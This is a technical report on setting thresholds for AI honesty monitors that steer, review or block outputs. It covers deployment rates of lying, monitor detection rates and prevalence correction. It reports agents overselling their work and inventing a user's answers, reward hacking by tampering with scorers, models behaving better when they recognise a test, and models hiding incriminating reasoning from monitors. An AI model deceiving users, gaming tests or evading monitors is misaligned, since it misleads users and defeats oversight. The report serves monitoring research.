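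| Revision, OLMo-3.1-32B on BoolQ | 21% | 1% | 6% | 4.2% | 77% | 32 | 6 |
| Human review (invented rates) | 90% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 93% | 167 | 0 |

OLMo's revision repairs a much smaller share of flagged outputs than Llama-3.1-8B's, but it makes as many repairs in total. Its low corruption rate allows a looser threshold, which flags far more of the lies for revision.

Using one threshold for both steering and human review would make at least one of them work worse. Steering at the threshold that suits human review would make about 104 repairs and 423 corruptions. If reviewers saw only the outputs above the steering threshold, they would correct about 87 lies instead of 167. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several available actions can set two or three thresholds on the same score, one for each action.

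A threshold can also move when the response to an alarm changes. Swets and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become readier to report a suspected cancer on a mammogram because a less invasive needle biopsy had made false alarms less harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about defences against fraud. More false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to call back before a large transfer than if it is to block routine calls.

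The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions and so more of the alarms are correct. An honesty monitor could also be selective, for example by steering only when an agent reports on a task that had a tool error.

The formula's terms have slightly different meanings for blocking. Blocking doesn't correct lies, so r becomes the share of flagged lies it stops, and L becomes the value of stopping one. Every blocked honest answer is unusable, so k is 100%, but C is only the harm from a missing answer. Whether blocking should have a looser threshold than steering depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

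### Evidence from robots

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of calculation directly in *RESCUE*, using monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm will fail its task. They saved the state of the robot and its software at regular points, then restarted from the same point with different interventions and compared the outcomes. A false alarm here can make the robot abandon an attempt that would have succeeded and start again, but it doesn't corrupt an answer.

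The researchers derived a break-even false-alarm rate by dividing the time saved by stopping failures early by the time lost to an unnecessary restart, then adjusting for how common failures are. In one of the main tests, the robot failed 13.7% of the time and a simple monitor caught 88% of the failures. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. The researchers had set its threshold to give a rate of 5% on other data. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would have needed a false-alarm rate of only about 3% to break even.

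They then chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the test data. None of the eight was clearly better than never intervening. The slope rule predicts this for a weak monitor with a costly intervention, because if no part of the ROC curve is steep enough, the best threshold is above every score.

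When the same alarms triggered a short scripted recovery movement instead of a full restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. Prevalence also mattered, as one monitor did reduce costs in a weakened version of the robot that failed 34% of the time. The study's costs were assumed, and every failure was a timeout in simulation, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. It still confirms that a monitor can predict failures well and be worse than never intervening, because 61 of 75 checks on accuracy and timing favoured the monitors, while none of the 15 cost comparisons with never intervening did.

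### Building the prior into a steering gate

Some steering methods already calculate a probability before they intervene. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) does this for each neuron, meaning each number in the model's activations at a given layer. It fits one normal distribution to the neuron's values in examples of unwanted behaviour and another to its values in examples of wanted behaviour. As the model writes, the method uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the neuron's current value came from the unwanted group, and steers the neuron only if that probability is above one half.

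The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of unwanted behaviour before looking at the neuron. GAPS sets this prior to one half, so the gate opens whenever the neuron's current value is more likely under unwanted than under wanted behaviour (a likelihood ratio above 1). With a prior of 2%, the ratio would have to exceed 49. The cutoff of one half for the updated probability also assumes that rL = kC. With the steering rates from the download experiment and L = C, that cutoff would fall to 33%, and the ratio required at a 2% prior to about 24.

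Fereidouni and colleagues point out that an operator who expects mostly harmless use could lower the prior, but they did not test this. They tested GAPS on toxic text and on removing mentions of a topic, not on lies. On Gemma-3, an existing method that decides when to steer reduced toxic outputs from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding GAPS reduced them to 0.48% under the same limits on loss of general performance.

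A simpler gate steered a neuron whenever its value was in the typical range for unwanted behaviour, even if the value was just as typical of wanted behaviour. The probability gate did better in all eight combinations of model, task and existing method, which supports weighing both explanations.

For honesty, though, the neuron may be the wrong place to apply a low prior. GAPS keeps neurons with an AUROC as low as about 0.61. If the two distributions have the same spread, such a neuron would need a value about ten standard deviations above its normal average to reach a likelihood ratio of 49, so the gate would almost never open. The evidence that an output is a lie comes from many neurons together, so it makes more sense to apply the prior once, when deciding whether to steer the output, and to use the neuron gate only to choose where to steer. The gate's prior should then be the share of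 lies among outputs selected for steering, which should be higher.

### When the rates change with the threshold

The best threshold depends on how the intervention affects outputs right at the threshold, which may differ from its average effect on all flagged outputs. Honest outputs that barely trigger the alarm may be harder to corrupt than the most suspicious ones. For example, if steering corrupts 40% of the honest outputs with the highest scores but only 10% of those just below the current threshold, lowering the threshold may be worthwhile even though the average corruption rate suggests otherwise. The textbook rule ignores this variation because it treats the consequences of a false alarm as fixed. So do the tables above, which use one repair rate and one corruption rate at every threshold.

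Both rates also depend on the intervention's strength, so an operator should compare combinations of strength and threshold. Choosing the strength first, on data that is half lies, and then the threshold can miss the best combination, because damage to honest outputs counts too little in such data.

Waiting longer before raising an alarm makes it more reliable but leaves less of the run for steering to change. Li and colleagues found that their detectors were no better than guessing after an agent's first step (an average AUROC of 0.51), but reached 0.80 after ten steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the chance of rescuing a robot depended on both the moment and the action. In one test, 14 of 66 failed attempts had at least one point from which continuing would probably have succeeded, and 33 had one from which the scripted recovery movement would. For a weakened version of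 the robot, the counts were 50 of 51 for continuing and 43 of 51 for the recovery movement.

Developers still need to measure r and k even when a monitor's probabilities are accurate. Vasudev and colleagues corrected their monitor's overconfidence, which cut its calibration error by about half for two of the three agents. Intervening still didn't improve any agent's results on the question-answering tasks. In the household simulation, the correction made the monitor intervene too rarely, because the researchers had mostly trained and tuned it on different tasks.

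Statistical guarantees for monitors often cover the alarm but not the effects of acting on it. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a method for learning when to interrupt an agent, with a guaranteed limit on how often it does so unnecessarily. The interruption might end the run, hand the task to a stronger model or make the agent choose a different next step. The guarantees are the same for all three actions, but according to the paper, the action's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application. An operator can therefore have a guaranteed limit on false alarms without knowing whether the system does more good than harm.

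Zhang's formula for deciding when to revise an answer can weight spoiled answers differently from repaired ones. It starts with the number of repaired answers, then subtracts a penalty λ for each spoiled one and a penalty η for computing time. But the experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0, so they weight spoiled and repaired answers equally and ignore computing time.

### Do rare, catastrophic lies justify a very low threshold?

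Some lies could do enormous harm, such as one that conceals an agent's sabotage of a safety test. One could argue that the operator should therefore intervene at the slightest suspicion and accept many false alarms.

The formula partly supports this. The best threshold depends on p × L, the prevalence multiplied by the value of a repair, so a lie that is ten times rarer must be ten times worse to justify the same threshold. Suppose that one output in 100,000 is a catastrophic lie and that repairing one is worth as much as avoiding 10,000 corrupted honest answers. With the monitor and steering rates used above, the best FPR is about 3%. In a million outputs, steering would then repair about 4 of the 10 catastrophic lies and corrupt about 8,200 honest answers. The benefit would exceed the damage by the equivalent of about 32,000 corrupted answers.

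Instead of steering, the operator could send flagged outputs to reviewers. Suppose each review costs a tenth as much as corrupting an honest answer, and reviewers recognise 90% of the lies they see. The best FPR is then about 10%. The reviewers would look at about 100,000 outputs and stop about 8 of the 10 lies without corrupting any honest answers. The net benefit would be more than twice that of steering. Even if reviewers recognised only half of the lies, review would do slightly better than steering. So high stakes do justify a very low threshold, but primarily for an intervention that leaves honest answers intact. Smits makes a similar allowance for the Youden index in medical screening, where a positive result may only send someone to a doctor.

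The case for steering also assumes that a corrupted honest answer does only ordinary harm, but this depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that all the catastrophic lies occur in reports on safety tests, which make up one output in 1,000, so that 1% of these reports are lies. If the harm comes from people believing a false report, it is the same whether the model lied or steering made a true report false. Then L = C for these reports, and the best FPR is only about 0.3%, even though the stakes are very high. The threshold could be somewhat looser if many corrupted reports wrongly said that a safe system had failed, since that mistake is usually less dangerous.

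But L can be far greater than C when the lie hides something dangerous. An agent that lies to conceal sabotage will probably do more damage later, while an honest agent will not, even if steering has spoiled its report. A low threshold for steering may then be justified if nobody has time to review the output and the system can't pause the agent. If it can pause the agent, a false alarm causes a delay instead of a false answer, and a person can investigate the suspected sabotage, which steering the report would not undo.

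Two of these numbers are also very uncertain. The 56% repair rate comes from agents that failed to admit a missing file or a broken tool, and steering might work less well on a model that is hiding something important. The estimate of L is little more than a guess, and making it ten times larger in this example raises the best FPR from about 3% to about 17%. Metz and colleagues also warn that, for large risks in medicine, costs can't simply be added up when the worst outcome, such as death, can happen only once.

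Lowering the threshold also helps only if the catastrophic lies score just below it. If the monitor gives those lies about the same scores as ordinary honest answers, a lower threshold adds false alarms almost as fast as it catches the lies.

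## How often do deployed models lie?

The worked examples above mostly assumed that 2% of outputs are lies. In real use, researchers found clear cases of dishonesty in about 2% of sessions in one set of coding-agent logs, about 0.1% of sessions in another, and a few tenths of a percent of ChatGPT replies. These rates are all far below the 50% in the download experiment. None of the measurements counts only statements that the model believed to be false, so each figure depends on what the researchers looked for and how they labelled it.

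### Coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Just over half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

Transluce looked for "overselling", which means describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence in the session supports. The agent must have had the accurate information in its tool results, logs or reasoning, but it need not have meant to deceive. An agent that says the tests passed without having run any is overselling, even if it expects them to pass.

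Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each session against a rubric. It marked a case as severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code being deployed. While refining the rubric, the researchers had a second model argue against every severe verdict and reviewed the disagreements.

| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
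|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both sources, the severe rate is about 1.1%.

The severe cases are closer to lies than the rest. In one, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only empty answers. It made up an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't get past. The agent had written the link itself and seen the update go live, so it may well have believed the link was there.

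Even so, the rate of lies could be somewhat higher or lower than 1.8%. Serious consequences alone can make a case severe, so the figure would include some honest mistakes. But the judge had to treat doubtful cases as not severe, and Transluce found lies of omission hard to detect. The rate of lies is probably still far below 34.7%, because under the rubric a case is severe whenever the agent's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false.

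The figures also describe models that are no longer the newest. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling count.

### ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has published rates for ordinary chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. They also sampled about 200,000 with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, from December 2025 and January 2026. Another model graded the last reply in each conversation and could read the reasoning behind it. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data.

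| What the model did | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Presented information as true although its reasoning indicated it was not | 268 | 322 |
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65 | 207 |
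| Claimed to be working in the background when it was not | 16 | 8 |

The behaviour in the first row is the closest to a lie in the strict sense, and about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies showed it. Because one reply can count in several rows, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that showed at least one of these behaviours is between 0.3% and 1.0%, depending on how much the rows overlap.

These rates are per reply, whereas Transluce's are per session. If each reply had an independent 0.32% chance of containing a lie, about 3% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Lies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower. Operators need the per-reply rate if they steer or block individual replies, and the per-session rate if they review whole sessions.

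### Lower cheating rates in new models

Some of the newest models cheat much less often in tests. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

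Cheating here means reward hacking, such as tampering with the scorer or overstepping a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The cheating rates are not rates of lying, because an agent can cheat openly or lie about a task on which it did not cheat. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, however common that kind of task is in real use.

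Measured cheating rates can differ between tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports that on another benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

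Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one of peralice's scenarios, which was designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, but they suggest that a newer model can score low partly because it recognises the test.

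Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a given transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Tests can therefore underestimate how often a model lies, because it behaves better when it recognises a test. They can also overestimate it, because their scenarios tempt the model more than real tasks do.

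OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on more realistic work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, which includes more than deception. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, missed cases may explain some of the drop in flags.

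### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Researchers have good reason to put many lies in a test set, because they need them to measure the TPR. But a test set that is half lies gives a PPV that almost no operator will see in practice. At prevalence p,

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

For 100,000 outputs, the table applies this to Li and colleagues' detector from the download experiment, which had a true positive rate of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 19.2%.

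| Prevalence | Lies flagged | Honest outputs flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,200 | 9,600 | 82% |
| 10% | 8,640 | 17,280 | 33% |
| 2% | 1,728 | 18,816 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 19,181 | 0.4% |

The detector and threshold are the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds that an output is a lie by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. If half of the outputs are lies, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1. If one output in 1,000 is a lie, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:222, so there are about 222 false alarms for every lie caught.

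Steering breaks even at a prevalence of about 10%, as calculated earlier, which corresponds to the second row, where a third of the alarms are correct. In the rows below it, steering would do more harm than good.

A stricter threshold helps, but may not be enough when lies are rare. The better monitor from the previous section, with an AUROC of 0.96, has a TPR of 56% at a 1% FPR. At that threshold, its PPV is 98% at 50% prevalence, 86% at 10%, 53% at 2% and 5% at 0.1%.

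### Why one average misleads

Severe overselling was about 18 times as common in the SWE-chat sessions as in Transluce's own. In this example, an operator has 10,000 sessions of each kind and steers whenever the better monitor raises an alarm at a 1% FPR. Each severe case counts as a lie, and the steering rates and equal weights are the same as before.

Among the sessions like SWE-chat's, 180 contain lies. The monitor flags about 101 of them, along with 98 of the 9,820 honest sessions, so about half of the alarms are correct. Steering repairs 56 lies and corrupts 27 honest sessions. Among the sessions like Transluce's own, only 10 contain lies. The monitor flags about 6 of those and 100 honest sessions, and steering repairs 3 lies and corrupts 27 honest sessions.

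The average prevalence across all 20,000 sessions is 0.95%, slightly above the break-even point of about 0.9% for this monitor and threshold. Steering therefore does a little good overall, but an operator who knew only the average would not see that it does considerable good in the first group and harm in the second. The next table uses the normal model from the previous section to compare this arrangement with two better ones. Net value is repairs minus corruptions.

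| How the operator sets the threshold | Net value, sessions like SWE-chat's | Net value, sessions like Transluce's own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% FPR for both | +30 | −24 | +6 |
| Best single threshold (0.24% FPR) | +30 | −4 | +26 |
| Separate thresholds (0.5% and 0.01% FPR) | +33 | 0 | +33 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the single threshold stricter. Separate thresholds add about another quarter, mainly because the monitor almost stops steering in the second group. An operator could get nearly the same result by turning steering off for that group.

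To set separate thresholds, the operator has to sort outputs by something visible before the monitor scores them, such as the customer, the type of task or whether a tool has failed. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Pressure from instructions also matters, since the models in Glover's scenarios were rarely honest when ordered to hide a problem.

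A few users can also dominate an average. Transluce separately measured how often agents weakened tests or reviews without permission, and almost half of the severe cases in SWE-chat came from one user. This user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review, which may have given the agents more rules to break.

A few broad groups of traffic with very different rates are more useful to an operator than dozens of small ones whose rates are mostly noise. For example, the 0.1% rate in Transluce's own sessions represents between two and five cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

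Rates also change with each new model, and some get worse. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misstated or invented tool results more than tripled, while the rate of false claims of background work fell by half. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, so an estimate of prevalence can go out of date before a new model is released. Changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of this variation.

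Before releasing a new model, developers can estimate how often it will lie by giving it real conversations from the previous model and having it write the next reply. Williams and colleagues used this method to predict that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results 198 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 207. They also predicted that it would give information contradicted by its own reasoning 127 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 322. For one rarer behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

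Operators without private logs can make predictions from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. These predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a prevalence of 10% from 0.1%, but not 2% from 0.5%.

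### Estimating prevalence from an imperfect monitor

Once a monitor is running, the operator knows what share of outputs it flags. This flag rate is not the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed lies:

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is usually written with the specificity, the share of honest outputs that the monitor correctly passes, which equals 1 − FPR:

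p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (TPR + specificity − 1)

Suppose the monitor with a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 1% flags 2.1% of outputs. The specificity is 99%, so the estimated prevalence is (0.021 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.56 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.011 / 0.55, or 2%.

The correction works well when most flags are real lies, but it becomes sensitive to small errors in the assumed FPR when the flag rate is close to the FPR. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, the same monitor flags 1.055% of outputs, and nearly all of these flags are false alarms. The table shows the prevalence an operator would estimate using slightly wrong values for the FPR when the true FPR is 1%.

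| FPR the operator assumes | Estimate when true prevalence is 2% | Estimate when true prevalence is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.46% |
| 0.9% | 2.2% | 0.28% |
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 1.8% | −0.08% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the FPR hardly matters in the middle column, but in the last column it either nearly triples the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within a tenth of a point takes about 38,000 honest outputs (at 95% confidence). The FPR must also be the same in deployment as in the test, which is unlikely if, for example, the deployed model's users write more fiction.

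Moderate errors in the TPR change the estimate less. If the monitor flags 2.1% of outputs and the true TPR is 46% instead of 56%, the prevalence is 2.4% instead of 2%. But a TPR measured on the wrong kind of lie can be off by much more. One of the detectors described earlier flagged only 9% of the lies that models told unprompted. With that TPR and the same FPR of 1%, a flag rate of 2.1% would mean that about 14% of outputs are lies.

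The same reasoning applies to the published rates, because the models that labelled the data are imperfect monitors. If Transluce's judge had wrongly marked 1% of acceptable sessions as severe, more than half of the 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions it marked as severe would be false alarms. However, it marked only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe, so even if all those verdicts were wrong, its FPR there was about 0.1%. If its FPR was similar on SWE-chat, nearly all the sessions it marked as severe there are real cases under the rubric. An operator can use the same check, since the flag rate in a group of outputs where lies are very rare gives an approximate upper limit on the FPR in that group.

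When lies are rare, checking flagged outputs by hand gives a better estimate of their prevalence than subtracting an assumed FPR. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers who checked 1,000 randomly chosen flags would find about 53 lies, or 5.3%. Multiplying 5.3% by the flag rate of 1.055% shows that about 0.056% of all outputs are caught lies. Dividing that by the TPR of 56% gives a prevalence of 0.1%. Sampling error would put the estimate between about 0.07% and 0.13%. This method doesn't need the FPR, but it does need the TPR, which an operator can check with random audits of unflagged outputs.

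## How many lies do current monitors catch at low false-alarm rates?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, monitors with an FPR of 1% caught from a few percent to more than 90% of the lies or hidden misconduct. The monitor in the worked examples above, which catches 56% at that rate, is near the middle of this range. The results vary partly because some monitors are better than others, and partly because researchers obtained the lies in different ways and measured the 1% on different kinds of honest output.

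### Why the AUROC says little about strict thresholds

The AUROC is the average TPR across all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a monitor's performance there can change its AUROC by at most 0.01. But this is the part of the curve that matters for steering. In the example with 2% prevalence, where missed lies and false alarms are equally harmful, the best FPR was 0.6%.

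A monitor that scored 95% of lies above every honest output and the other 5% at random would have an AUROC of 0.975 and catch 95% of lies at a 1% FPR. A second monitor might score 2.5% of honest outputs, perhaps the fiction, above every lie and the rest below every lie. Its AUROC would also be 0.975, but it would catch no lies at a 1% FPR, because any threshold high enough to flag only 1% of honest outputs would be above every lie's score.

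Real monitors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ widely in how much they catch at a low FPR. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested several on BashArena, a set of computing tasks in which some agents also had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords. Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript without the agent's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.976, and one of the researchers' probes had 0.980. At a 1% FPR, Haiku flagged 35% of the steps from the point where the agent began the harmful task, and the probe flagged 73%. If monitors for lies had these rates, and steering worked as it did in the download experiment, steering would break even when about 1.4% of answers were lies with Haiku's rates, and about 0.7% with the probe's.

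GPT-6.1 Sol could not reach a 1% FPR because between 5% and 12% of the honest steps either got its maximum score of 100 or triggered its provider's safety filter, which the researchers counted as an alarm. No threshold can separate outputs that share the top score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse problem on a similar set of tasks, where Anthropic's filter stopped it from scoring about half of one agent's harmful steps and 5% of the honest ones. Counting those refusals as alarms gives an FPR of about 5% even if the monitor raises no other false alarms.

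The AgentDecept probe described at the start is a more extreme case, since it caught only 19% of the runs with false claims at a 1% FPR. Zhang and colleagues also tested a combined detector that raises an alarm for false claims, omissions or evasive wording. It had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 18% at a 1% FPR, 36% at 2% and 74% at 5%. These figures are rough. The 19%, for example, is 7 runs out of 37, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

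The AgentDecept probe was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't read the agents' own activations. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations Google doesn't publish, so the researchers ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM could infer from the transcript, and would miss any information that was in Gemini's activations but not in the transcript.

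### Instructed, trained and spontaneous lies

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses test sets in which models are instructed to lie, trained to lie, or put under pressure to see whether they lie. In one, the model is told to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, the model has been trained to know the user's gender and to deny knowing it. In a third, the model gives a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or hacking when the context is harmful, although it has shown elsewhere that it believes something different.

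Unprompted lies most resemble what an operator will encounter, but few are available to study. Even under pressure, GPT-6 Astra deceived in only 7 of the 405 AgentDecept runs that received a clear verdict, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. Most published true-positive rates were therefore measured on instructed lies.

Many current probes build on one published in 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Its developers gave Llama-3.3-70B factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then trained a logistic regression on the activations of one layer to tell the two conditions apart. The probe scores each token in an answer, and the answer's score is the average. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% FPR. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold error described earlier, the TPR on role-play scenarios,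 in which the model plays a character, fell from 96% to 73%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve on such probes with more training data and larger classifiers. Their dataset, FIBS, contains about 163,000 conversations of 28 types. Half of the conversations include a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something the model has just read. Most conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. To monitor an agent, the software adds a similar question after each step, fills in "No" and then "Yes" as the agent's reply, and uses the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. This difference is high if "No" looks like a lie.

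The best probe varied from model to model. SHADE-Arena is another set of tasks with secret harmful instructions. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to pay back friends after a holiday also scheduled a secret transfer of 5,000 and labelled it "resort fees". At a 1% FPR, a probe called EFC, which combines six layers and all the tokens in the last exchange, caught 73% of the steps after the misconduct began for Qwen3.5-397B, 65% for Kimi K3 and 29% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. The simplest linear probe did better for Nemotron, catching 46%.

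These percentages may understate how many bad runs a probe would catch, because every step after the misconduct begins counts as a positive, even if it is harmless, and one alarm may be enough to stop the run. The percentages also measure hidden misconduct, which includes more than lying.

Most detectors do worse on lies that models have been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at maths. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of honest outputs that the monitor passes. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the gap between the TPR and the FPR, which is zero for a monitor that does no better than chance.

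| Detector | Gap between TPR and FPR, instructed lies | Gap, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 70 points | 4 points |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 62 points | 30 points |
| Classifier on 50 unrelated questions | 70 points | 0 points |

A judge model that could read the reasoning had a gap of 64 points on the trained lies. This overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. On instructed lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge's gap was 6 points.

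Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, rather than training it to, the Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance. The probe on "did you lie?" kept a gap of 70 points. Some detectors apparently fail on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it.

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar problem with lies told under pressure. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, such as a chess program that learns it will be shut down if it plays too well. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, training them on half the lie types and testing them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. They don't report TPRs at a fixed FPR, but under the normal model used earlier, these AUROCs correspond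 to catching about 50% of familiar lies and 6% to 9% of new ones at a 1% FPR.

The next table lists results for which researchers measured the TPR at a strict threshold.

| Monitor and test | How the model came to deceive | AUROC | Caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe with corrected threshold (Cooney and colleagues) | Played a character | – | 73% | 1% of chat answers |
| EFC probe, Qwen3.5-397B on BashArena (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Secret instructions | 0.980 | 73% of steps | 1% of steps |
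| EFC probe, Kimi K3 on BashArena (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Secret instructions | 0.991 | 92% of steps | 1% of steps |
| Larger probe, denials of a hidden sales goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Training | 0.997 | 94% | 2% of honest denials |
| Probe for false claims (Zhang and colleagues) | Pressure, with no order to lie | 0.979 | 19% of runs | 1% of turns |

The lowest figure comes from the only test in which nobody had told or trained the model to deceive. This fits the results for the two detectors described at the start, which caught fewer than 10% of unprompted lies. The tests also used different models and monitors, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the kind of lie. Still, an operator who has only a TPR for instructed lies should expect a lower TPR in use.

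### Where the studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of the same types of trained model. They report AUROCs above 0.90 on four, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at maths on purpose.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Even the Apollo-style probe, with its gap of 4 points, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so AUROC can be fairly high even when a strict threshold catches almost nothing. The newer probes seem better, but the signal they detect may not be very well hidden. A simple baseline, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having been untruthful, did about as well as the larger probe (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908).

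Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model that does badly at maths doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. When the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If they are right, some of the "missed lies" in both studies are sincere denials.

The studies also had different results on whether more varied training data helps. In the fine-tuning study, combining several types of lie did not improve detection of new types, and most of the gains came within the first 400 examples. With FIBS, performance was still rising at 153,000 examples. Label quality may partly explain the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong, while review changed about a quarter of the labels in the fine-tuning study. The model may also have been unable to recognise some of that study's lies.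 In one setting, a star next to an answer influenced the model's choice, but its explanation didn't mention the star, perhaps because the model did not detect the star's influence.

All three studies found that detection generally works better on more capable models. Hopkins and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 from Qwen3-235B just by asking it whether a transcript contained a lie. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe for the smallest Qwen model caught only 14% of the steps that counted as misconduct. But more capable models might also be better at evading a monitor, which Cooney and colleagues did not ask their models to do.

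### When a stated FPR of 1% is wrong

The error in the Apollo threshold shows how much calibration matters. The threshold was originally set on single tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting it lowered the TPR, so the original threshold must have been too low, and more than 1% of ordinary answers must have scored above it.

Differences in length could cause such an error. Suppose an operator calibrates on 950 long answers of 200 tokens and 50 short answers of 4 tokens, and the short ones score high. The short answers contribute only 200 of the 190,200 tokens, or 0.1%. A threshold that 1% of tokens exceed could therefore flag all 50 of them, which would make the real FPR 5%.

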